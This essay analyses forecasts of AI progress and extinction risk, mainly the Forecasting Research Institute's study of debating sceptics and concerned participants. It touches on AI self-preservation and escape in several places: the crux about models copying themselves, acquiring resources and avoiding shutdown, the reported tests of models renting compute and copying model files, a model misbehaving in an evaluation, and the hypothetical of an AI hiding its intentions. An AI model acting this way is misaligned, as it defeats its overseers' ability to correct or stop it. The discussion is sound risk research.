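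AI's results in mathematics surprised people again a year later. The institute also runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which in August and September 2025 asked 277 experts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2027, rising to 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Many who gave lower forecasts doubted that current methods could produce the deep new ideas required. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reported that two organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean endorsed the proof the next day.

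Which forecasts this settles depends on their exact wording. Some LEAP panellists had given low figures partly because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, so an official answer could lag behind the proof. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, so a proof that a mathematician guided doesn't qualify. The median forecast was December 2035, from only 17 forecasters.

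In spring 2026, the panel forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

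Forecasters don't always underestimate AI, though. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports on predictions for 2025 that people registered in advance. Taken together, they were about right on benchmarks, too low on companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Amodei forecast that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year. That year ends in about a month, and the forecast will almost certainly fail, since even at Anthropic people still direct and review the work.

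### The Olympiad and the likelihood ratio

The best-known forecast in the dispute concerns the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's strongest school students. In November 2021 Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be able to win a gold medal by the end of 2025, about double the figure on a public forecasting site at the time. Christiano first said 4%, then raised his figure to 8% after going through ten years of past papers and noticing how often four of the six problems were enough for gold. He published both forecasts early in 2022 and asked Yudkowsky whether he wanted any changes.

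Yudkowsky had given the end of 2025 as the deadline, while Christiano meant an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he hoped to settle the bet on his version because it was more precise.

An experimental OpenAI model reached the gold standard at the last of those contests, in July 2025, according to the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, whom Willison quotes in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. The model had the same two sessions of four and a half hours as the students, had no tools or internet, and had to write its proofs in ordinary language. A Google model reached the same standard. The market resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed the outcome.

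To see how far this should change anyone's mind, divide the probability that one view gave to the result by the probability that the other gave to it. The answer is called the likelihood ratio, and it multiplies the odds:

odds afterwards = odds before × (probability of the result on view A ÷ probability of the result on view B)

Here the ratio is 16 ÷ 8, or 2. Someone who had thought Yudkowsky and Christiano equally likely to have the better picture of AI should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, a probability of 67%. Someone who had favoured Christiano by ten to one should still favour him by five to one. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92 ÷ 84, or only about 1.1, in Christiano's favour. Christiano had worked this out beforehand and offered Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit" for a win, which means a doubling of the odds.

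Even that may be too much to conclude from the bet. A commenter objected that neither bettor had put much effort into the question, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much. He had written in advance that the bet mainly tested his hunch about a field he had never worked in, and was weak evidence about deep facts of intelligence. He still expected a gold medal to raise his probability of a hard (sudden) takeoff from about 30% to 50%, slightly more than doubling the odds. But he said he would update less if the AI won without solving the hardest problems, and both 2025 models failed on the sixth problem, the hardest in the paper.

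Both men also thought gold unlikely, so neither predicted it. The bet could not have shown whether practitioners are right to dismiss the risk of an AI takeover, because both men fear one.

On each of the tournament's four AI questions, the likelihood ratio favours the experts over the superforecasters by between 2.2 and 3.7. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to one, but this overstates the evidence because the results aren't independent. All four reflect the same surprise, the speed at which language models improved. The combined ratio is probably much closer to one of the individual ratios than to their product.

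### Successes that each side claims

Few of the predictions that people in this dispute claim as successes included a probability, and some were made after the event.

| Claim | What its author wrote in advance | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: at least 16% for Olympiad gold by the end of 2025 | The probability and the date, in 2021 | Happened |
| Cannell: one general learner gains many abilities as it grows | The general idea, in 2015, without a probability | Happened |
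| Cannell: AGI needs about as much training computation as GPT-4 | A smaller figure, in 2022, with a condition | Unresolved |
| Cannell: GPUs will out-compute all human brains in about a decade | The forecast and rough date, in 2022 | On track |
| LeCun: training on text alone can't teach a model some simple physical facts | The claim and an example, in January 2022 | Example failed |
| Barnett and colleagues: "you do get what you train for" | Nothing with a date; the essay is from 2025 | Mixed |

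Cannell deserves credit for the universal learning hypothesis, which he set out four years before OpenAI released GPT-2. But he predicted only a direction, not how much a given increase in scale would achieve. He contrasts the hypothesis with a failed prediction, that a simple network would gain only a few narrow skills, but he inferred that prediction himself from evolved modularity. Yudkowsky's defenders claim much the same success, because they too expected general systems when others expected separate modules. The result counts against people who expected separate modules, but it does little to decide between Cannell and Yudkowsky.

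The claim about training computation is harder to assess. Cannell's written estimate from 2022 was roughly 1,000 GPUs for a month. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, that is about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, within about a factor of ten of Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, about 2 × 10²⁵. That is close for this kind of estimate. But most people don't think GPT-4 was AGI, and companies have since trained much larger models without settling whether any of them is. These models don't refute the estimate, because it applied only to a company that knew how the brain learns. A critic could fairly call it unfalsifiable until someone has that knowledge.

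LeCun made the clearest mistake. On Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he said that no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, language models could answer such questions. His mistake should lower confidence in his judgement about what language models can't do, but it has less bearing on his view that intelligence brings no desire to dominate.

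### From capabilities to extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions and their views on long-term risks were all close to zero. Accuracy therefore did not show whose long-term judgement to trust, which the organisers had hoped to learn. On the AI questions, the AI experts did better than the superforecasters, and they were also more worried, with a median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 of 3% compared with 0.38%. But this compares only two groups on four closely related results. The near-zero correlations are also weak evidence, because most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI and participants' scores were bunched together, so a modest relationship could have gone unnoticed.

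A more basic reason to expect little from such comparisons is that the chance of catastrophe depends on at least three probabilities: that AI becomes able to overpower people, that it then has goals that would lead it to do so, and that nobody stops it. Suppose two forecasters have identical records on benchmarks and both put the first at 90%. One puts the second and third at 5% and 20%, which makes the risk 0.9%. The other puts them at 70% and 80%, which makes it about 50%. We can't use their forecasts of mathematics scores to decide which of them to believe.

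Waiting doesn't help much either. Hubinger gives at least a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, and LeCun less than 0.01%. If the decade passes without extinction, the likelihood ratio will be about 1.1 in LeCun's favour, or slightly more if Hubinger's figure is well above 10%. Christiano's figure of roughly 10% for a takeover in the next year can be tested much sooner, because each year without a takeover would count against it about as much as a whole decade without extinction would count against Hubinger's.

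Ordinary risks come with records. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* gives the example of John Graunt, who worked out from London's parish records in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children died before age six, a calculation anyone could repeat. No similar records exist for civilisations that built a superintelligence.

Forecasters can still choose questions that bear more directly on the danger. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposed tournaments that would still score short-term accuracy but also help advance long-term debates, and in a 2023 debate, worried and sceptical forecasters looked for such questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a newer set, including questions about smaller AI disasters, losses from cybercrime and when a major government will restrict the release of a model. By contrast, one of the tournament's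 main AI questions for 2030 is whether Bostrom will say that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, so a "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one, but it would be evidence about capabilities rather than danger.

Forecasts of alignment experiments would be more useful. For example, before researchers test whether models trained on longer tasks resist interruption more, each side could publish the probability it assigns to a positive result. If pessimists said 60% and optimists 15%, a positive result would favour the pessimists by four to one, and a negative one would favour the optimists by about two to one. Either result would provide at least as much evidence as the Olympiad bet, and that evidence would concern the goals of AI systems.

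## What happened when opponents debated for eight weeks

In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters failed to persuade each other about AI. Some critics suspected this was because participants were also debating pandemics and nuclear war and had too little time to absorb the arguments about AI. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people who debated only AI for eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the results, which also appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

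Eleven participants were sceptics who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. Nine of them were superforecasters, chosen for their forecasting skill rather than experience building AI, so the study is only indirect evidence about machine-learning practitioners. The other eleven, the concerned group, were AI-safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended or approved many of them.

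The study defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. This definition excludes some outcomes that many people fear. If AI took control but left billions of people alive and prosperous, the question would resolve as "no".

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
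|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The debate itself probably moved people even less than the medians suggest. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five became more worried and four became less worried.

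### Whether they misunderstood each other

The organisers tested four explanations for the gap. The first was the critics' suspicion that the two sides hadn't engaged properly. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with an opponent and had to summarise the opponent's views. Most sceptics also questioned specialists from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy.

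At the end, everyone listed the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists matched well. The concerned group knew that the sceptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong, killing everybody would be very hard, and the case for danger was mostly theoretical. The sceptics knew that the concerned group thought nobody had worked out how to align AI, progress was fast, and companies had reasons to be careless.

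The sceptics in the debate knew the arguments and remained sceptical, although Field's survey had suggested that scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research. Karger told Luisa Rodriguez in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours of debate would have produced agreement. But people can summarise an argument without appreciating its force, and some participants on both sides still felt misunderstood.

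A first encounter with the arguments seems to change people's estimates of the risk more than a long debate does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on the Harvard event where Soares presented his book's case. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher probability of catastrophe afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, none gave a higher probability and two gave a lower one. The audience had chosen to come, and Soares co-wrote the paper, so the result may not apply to a typical newcomer.

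Interviews with practitioners gave similar results. In early 2022 Vael Gates, then at Stanford, talked to 97 researchers who had recently published at leading machine-learning conferences. About three-quarters expected something like AGI eventually, but they were divided on whether alignment would be a serious problem. Common objections were that developers would solve it in the normal course of their work and that testing would catch faults before release. Months later, about half of those who answered a follow-up question said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

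### How to value a crux

The second explanation was that the two sides expected different things in the next few years. If so, they should be able to name events that would narrow their disagreement. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all about events by 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if that event happened.

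Some events would change a person's mind a lot but are very unlikely, and others are likely but would change little. To compare them, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated each question's value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to improve their forecast:

value = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

D(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

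- C is the crux, and P(C) is the person's probability that it comes true.
- U is an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100.
- P(U|C) is the person's probability of catastrophe if the crux comes true.
- D measures how far a forecast moves from p to q, using logarithms so that a change from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more than one from 15% to 15.1%.

A forecaster might give a 25% chance of catastrophe and a 20% chance that a particular crux comes true. Their forecast would fall to 6.2% if the crux came true and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. Weighted by their chances, these two forecasts must average 25%, because someone who expected to become more worried should already be more worried.

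With base-ten logarithms, the first outcome contributes 0.2 × 0.054 and the second 0.8 × 0.0025, for a total of about 0.013. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.244, so the crux is about 5% as informative as that. Most of the crux's value comes from the less likely outcome.

That was typical of the best questions anyone found. The median value of participants' favourite cruxes was 5.3% of an oracle's in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics. Nobody had applied this measure to AI forecasts before, so it is hard to say whether these figures are low for questions about the next seven years.

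### The best shared crux

To measure how well a question would bring two people together, the organisers paired every sceptic with every concerned participant and calculated how much closer each pair would be, on average, once they knew the answer. The best question was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could do three things:

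- make workable plans for copying themselves without human help
- acquire the money, computing power or other resources they need
- avoid being switched off when operating "in the wild", outside a controlled environment

The evaluators would have to see these abilities in real conditions or a close simulation, and would decide for themselves what counts as effective.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with a pair they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If evaluators found all three abilities, Blake's estimate would barely change but Yael's would rise to 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If they didn't, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to about 19 points.

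Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which the study combined into 22%. From that, it calculated an expected reduction in their gap of 1.2 points, or about 5%. Simple arithmetic with the same forecasts gives 1.0 point, because the study used a logarithmic measure. The finding would probably not appear, which would reassure Yael and bring the two closer together. If it did appear, they would be further apart than before.

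Yael had no reason to expect the gap to narrow, because by her own probabilities her forecast would still average 22.9% once the answer was known. The expected convergence comes entirely from giving some weight to Blake's view that the finding is unlikely. Two people who agreed about how likely an event was could therefore expect no reduction in a gap like this one, however much the event would change their forecasts.

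The sceptics' low starting point also limits how much any question could be expected to change their forecasts. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that they will ever raise that estimate to 1%. The median sceptic would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, if evaluators found the three abilities, but gave that finding only a 1% chance of happening.

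The evidence up to late 2026 doesn't appear to meet the criteria. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute found that leading models could rent cloud computing and copy model files protected by simple security, but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. Claude Mythos 5 later misbehaved in one of the institute's tests, which is evidence about how models behave but not about whether they could survive an attempt to shut them down. METR's October 2026 review attributed the low risk from Anthropic's models mainly to their limited abilities, which it probably wouldn't have done if the models could already support themselves and evade their makers.

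People may also disagree about whether a model has met the third criterion. One reader asked whether a model would pass by paying several cloud companies to run spare copies, or would have to break into secure computing clusters and hide there, which is far harder.

### What else would change their minds

The table shows the median answers to some of the other questions. Before considering any of these events, the median sceptic gave catastrophe a 0.1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%.

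| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event: sceptics | Chance of the event: concerned | Catastrophe if it happens: sceptics | Catastrophe if it happens: concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median for AI extinction reaches 5% | 5% | 30% | 1.0% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.1% | 6% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 0.1% | 2% |
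| Two major powers are at war for a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| AI provides key parts of the solution to a famous mathematics problem | 20% | 10% | 0.12% | 20% |

Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group would be greatly reassured if five leading alignment researchers became less worried, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question wouldn't change their forecasts at all. The sceptics were more likely to follow other superforecasters. People may expect those they trust to change their minds only for good reasons, so these answers needn't mean blind loyalty. Christiano is one of the five researchers, and his warnings in November 2026 give no sign that he has halved his estimate.

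The answer to the mathematics question is almost certainly yes, because it covered the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude helped to prove. The sceptics had thought a yes twice as likely as the concerned group did, so they deserve a little credit. Neither group expected it to matter much, yet AI's progress in mathematics led Patel to expect superintelligence sooner. Although he was revising a date rather than a probability of catastrophe, his reaction suggests that people may be poor at predicting which results will impress them.

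The study shows signs of this too. Concerned participants mostly said that new AI policies would make little difference to their forecasts, but some later became less worried because of political attention to AI. They also forecast the chance of catastrophe after a pair of AI disasters, the second worse than the first. Their median forecast was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour on a nearly identical version.

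Participants sometimes disagreed about whether an event would signal more danger or less. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. Across both groups, ten people thought such growth would signal more danger, eight thought it would signal less, and four thought it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that people could control very capable AI, while others took it to mean that very capable AI had arrived.

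### Agreement over a thousand years

The study found much more support for the third explanation, that the groups differed in their long-term expectations. Nearly all participants, though, expected powerful AI this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would surpass people's cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, slightly above the concerned group's 88%.

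The organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, in which AI causes extinction, halves the world's population, or lowers average well-being to below four out of ten within the next thousand years.

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The rows don't add up exactly because each figure is a separate median. The concerned group expected the danger to come soon and then nearly disappear, while the sceptics expected it to build up over centuries. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, compared with 2450 for the sceptics, three of whom said it would never happen.

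The sceptics gave several reasons for this delay. They thought a long tail of important tasks would still need people, as happened with self-driving cars, and that robots would develop more slowly than software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group. The most useful period to ask about is therefore the years just after AI surpasses people at most mental work. If companies quickly gave such systems control of money, factories and weapons, the sceptics would lose much of their reason for expecting four more centuries of human control.

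The 30% and 40% estimates are close partly because they combine different outcomes. The median probability that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100 was 0.02% among the sceptics and 12% among their opponents, a 600-fold difference. But the sceptics were slightly more worried that human misuse of AI would greatly reduce well-being this century. There is also no evidence that anyone can forecast a thousand years ahead, since most research on forecasting skill covers two years or less. Still, few sceptics thought AI was safe, and one said that "a 1% risk is a high risk".

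### Different starting points

The study found considerable support for the last explanation, that the two groups see the world differently in ways that go beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. People have often expected a new technology to transform society within a few years, and it took decades. The concerned group started from what happened to other species when humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents.

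Past technologies and the displacement of one species by another are both reasonable precedents for AI, but neither fits very well. Most technologies can't make plans, and no species was designed by the one it displaced. Facts can still slightly shift a prior based on these precedents. One concerned participant became less worried after learning more about how often other species had gone extinct after humans appeared. A sceptic pointed out that people dislike cockroaches but have never tried to kill them all.

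It would take a lot of evidence to overcome starting points this far apart. A 0.12% chance is odds of about 1 to 830, and a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, so a sceptic's odds would have to double nearly eight times to get from the first to the second. That would take about eight independent results, all pointing towards danger and each as informative as the Olympiad gold medal was about Yudkowsky's and Christiano's views.

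In theory, rational people shouldn't stay this far apart after explaining themselves. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people who start with the same priors, and who know each other's probabilities and rationality, must end up with the same probability, but it calls the assumption of identical priors doubtful in practice. The participants' answers about whose opinions would sway them show that they also didn't fully trust each other's reasoning. If they had disagreed only about facts, they should have given more weight to an opponent's considered forecast.

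### Arguments with many steps

The groups also differed in how far they trusted untested chains of reasoning. Sceptics tended to multiply the probabilities of everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants tended to multiply the probabilities of everything that would have to go right for it to survive.

With five independent steps at 50% each, the first method gives a 3% chance of extinction and the second gives 97%. The arithmetic is valid in both cases, so it can't show which outcome is the default. The steps also aren't independent. An AI capable enough to hide its intentions might also be capable enough to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, so one assumption could make several steps likely.

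Sceptics were also cautious because plausible theories about society often turn out to be wrong. One said that "reality usually overwhelms theory" unless the theory has a firm basis in something like mathematics. That is a sensible rule for most forecasts, but applied strictly it would prevent anyone from identifying a new kind of danger before the first example. Concerned participants were more willing to follow a theory, which can lead them to accept a persuasive story that leaves out the step that fails.

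Forecasting tournaments could test these habits on other subjects. Researchers could collect multi-step arguments about past technologies, hide which technology each was about, and compare how well each group judged the arguments. A group that did consistently better would deserve more trust on AI, though only a little more if AI is unlike anything before it.

### Who has to prove what

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that humans, after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, would die out within decades. The concerned group thought it was the claim that people would go on living safely beside something much more intelligent than themselves.

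In 2023 Rob Bensinger of MIRI suggested that much of the machine-learning field's calm comes from four habits of mind:

- treating a cautious prediction as if it were a cautious decision
- waiting for an unmistakable alarm that may never come
- assuming that AGI will resemble the AI systems people already know
- thinking of extinction as an abstract story, not as the deaths of people they love

He illustrated the first with an example Yudkowsky gave in 2001. Someone planning the income from a toll bridge is being cautious if they assume only half the expected drivers will use it, but someone deciding how strong to make the bridge should assume ten times as many will, most of them in heavy lorries. Similarly, a researcher who predicts modest effects from AI may sound careful while making the less cautious assumption about safety.

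Bensinger's distinction is useful, but his explanation assumes that researchers believe the danger is substantial and fail to act on that belief. One commenter replied that many of them have no settled probability of catastrophe, even if they give one in a survey, because they don't think abstract arguments provide much evidence either way. The eight-week study fits the commenter's account better, at least for its sceptics. They had thought hard about the danger, gave low probabilities, and said demonstrations would raise them.

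The two sides may also be answering different questions. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* gives the example of a die on which one face is known to have a star and three more might have one. Someone who counts only the known star gets a one-sixth chance of rolling a star, while someone who counts every possible star gets four-sixths. Similarly, a practitioner who wants positive evidence of danger and a risk researcher who wants danger ruled out could agree about every known fact and still report very different numbers.

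Which question to ask depends on how much harm a mistake would do. *Big bang, low bar* argues that the bar for taking a possible catastrophe seriously should be very low, and criticises the journal *Nature* for dismissing worries about AI as fearmongering without comparable expertise on the other side. That is a good reason to investigate the danger, but it doesn't show how much people should give up to reduce it, since someone could describe a possible catastrophe for almost any new technology.

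### When there is no second try

Several sceptics expected AI's dangers to become apparent before they became critical. The concerned group, like Yudkowsky and Soares, feared that humanity might not recover from the first serious mistake.

Their forecasts suggest that the sceptics are also much more confident that humanity would recover from a disaster. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, about ten times the figure for an existential catastrophe. The concerned group's figure was 32%, only slightly higher than its figure for an existential catastrophe. Most sceptics thought that even a disaster on that scale would probably leave enough people to rebuild.

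Irreversibility is a strong reason to avoid a step that could end humanity, even if that means giving up some benefits. But it isn't enough to determine how long to delay, because delay also does irreversible harm. If AI could cure a disease five years sooner, a five-year delay would mean the deaths of people who could have been saved.

### Careers and selection

Each side can explain the other's beliefs by pointing to the other's circumstances. Practitioners earn their living from AI, and people who think their work might kill everyone are more likely to leave it or never start. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* acknowledges that this kind of selection and optimism about solving technical problems could both lower researchers' estimates of the risk. The objections Gates heard also reflect engineers' experience that testing usually finds faults and later versions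 are usually better.

The concerned side has similar selection effects. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* describes how Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority after informal talks with researchers and investors who had already publicly warned about AI. Holden Karnofsky, who then led the organisation, wrote that no mainstream field had the relevant expertise. He may have been right, but this meant that the main advisers were people who were already worried. Open Philanthropy's money then helped build a profession for people who shared the worry, and its staff helped choose the concerned participants in the eight-week study.

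None of this shows that either side is wrong, and there is little evidence that incentives change anyone's estimate. Field, Douglas and Krueger's interviews couldn't separate the effect of incentives from that of better information. The organisers of the eight-week study noticed that the sceptics met more deadlines and answered more emails. They wondered whether personality played a part, but they didn't measure it.

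Researchers could learn more by asking several hundred AI researchers for private forecasts every six months and following those who move between companies, universities and safety organisations. If people's estimates changed mainly before they moved, selection would be the better explanation. If the estimates changed mainly afterwards, new colleagues, incentives or information would be more likely explanations, and asking those who moved which facts they had learned would help to separate the three.
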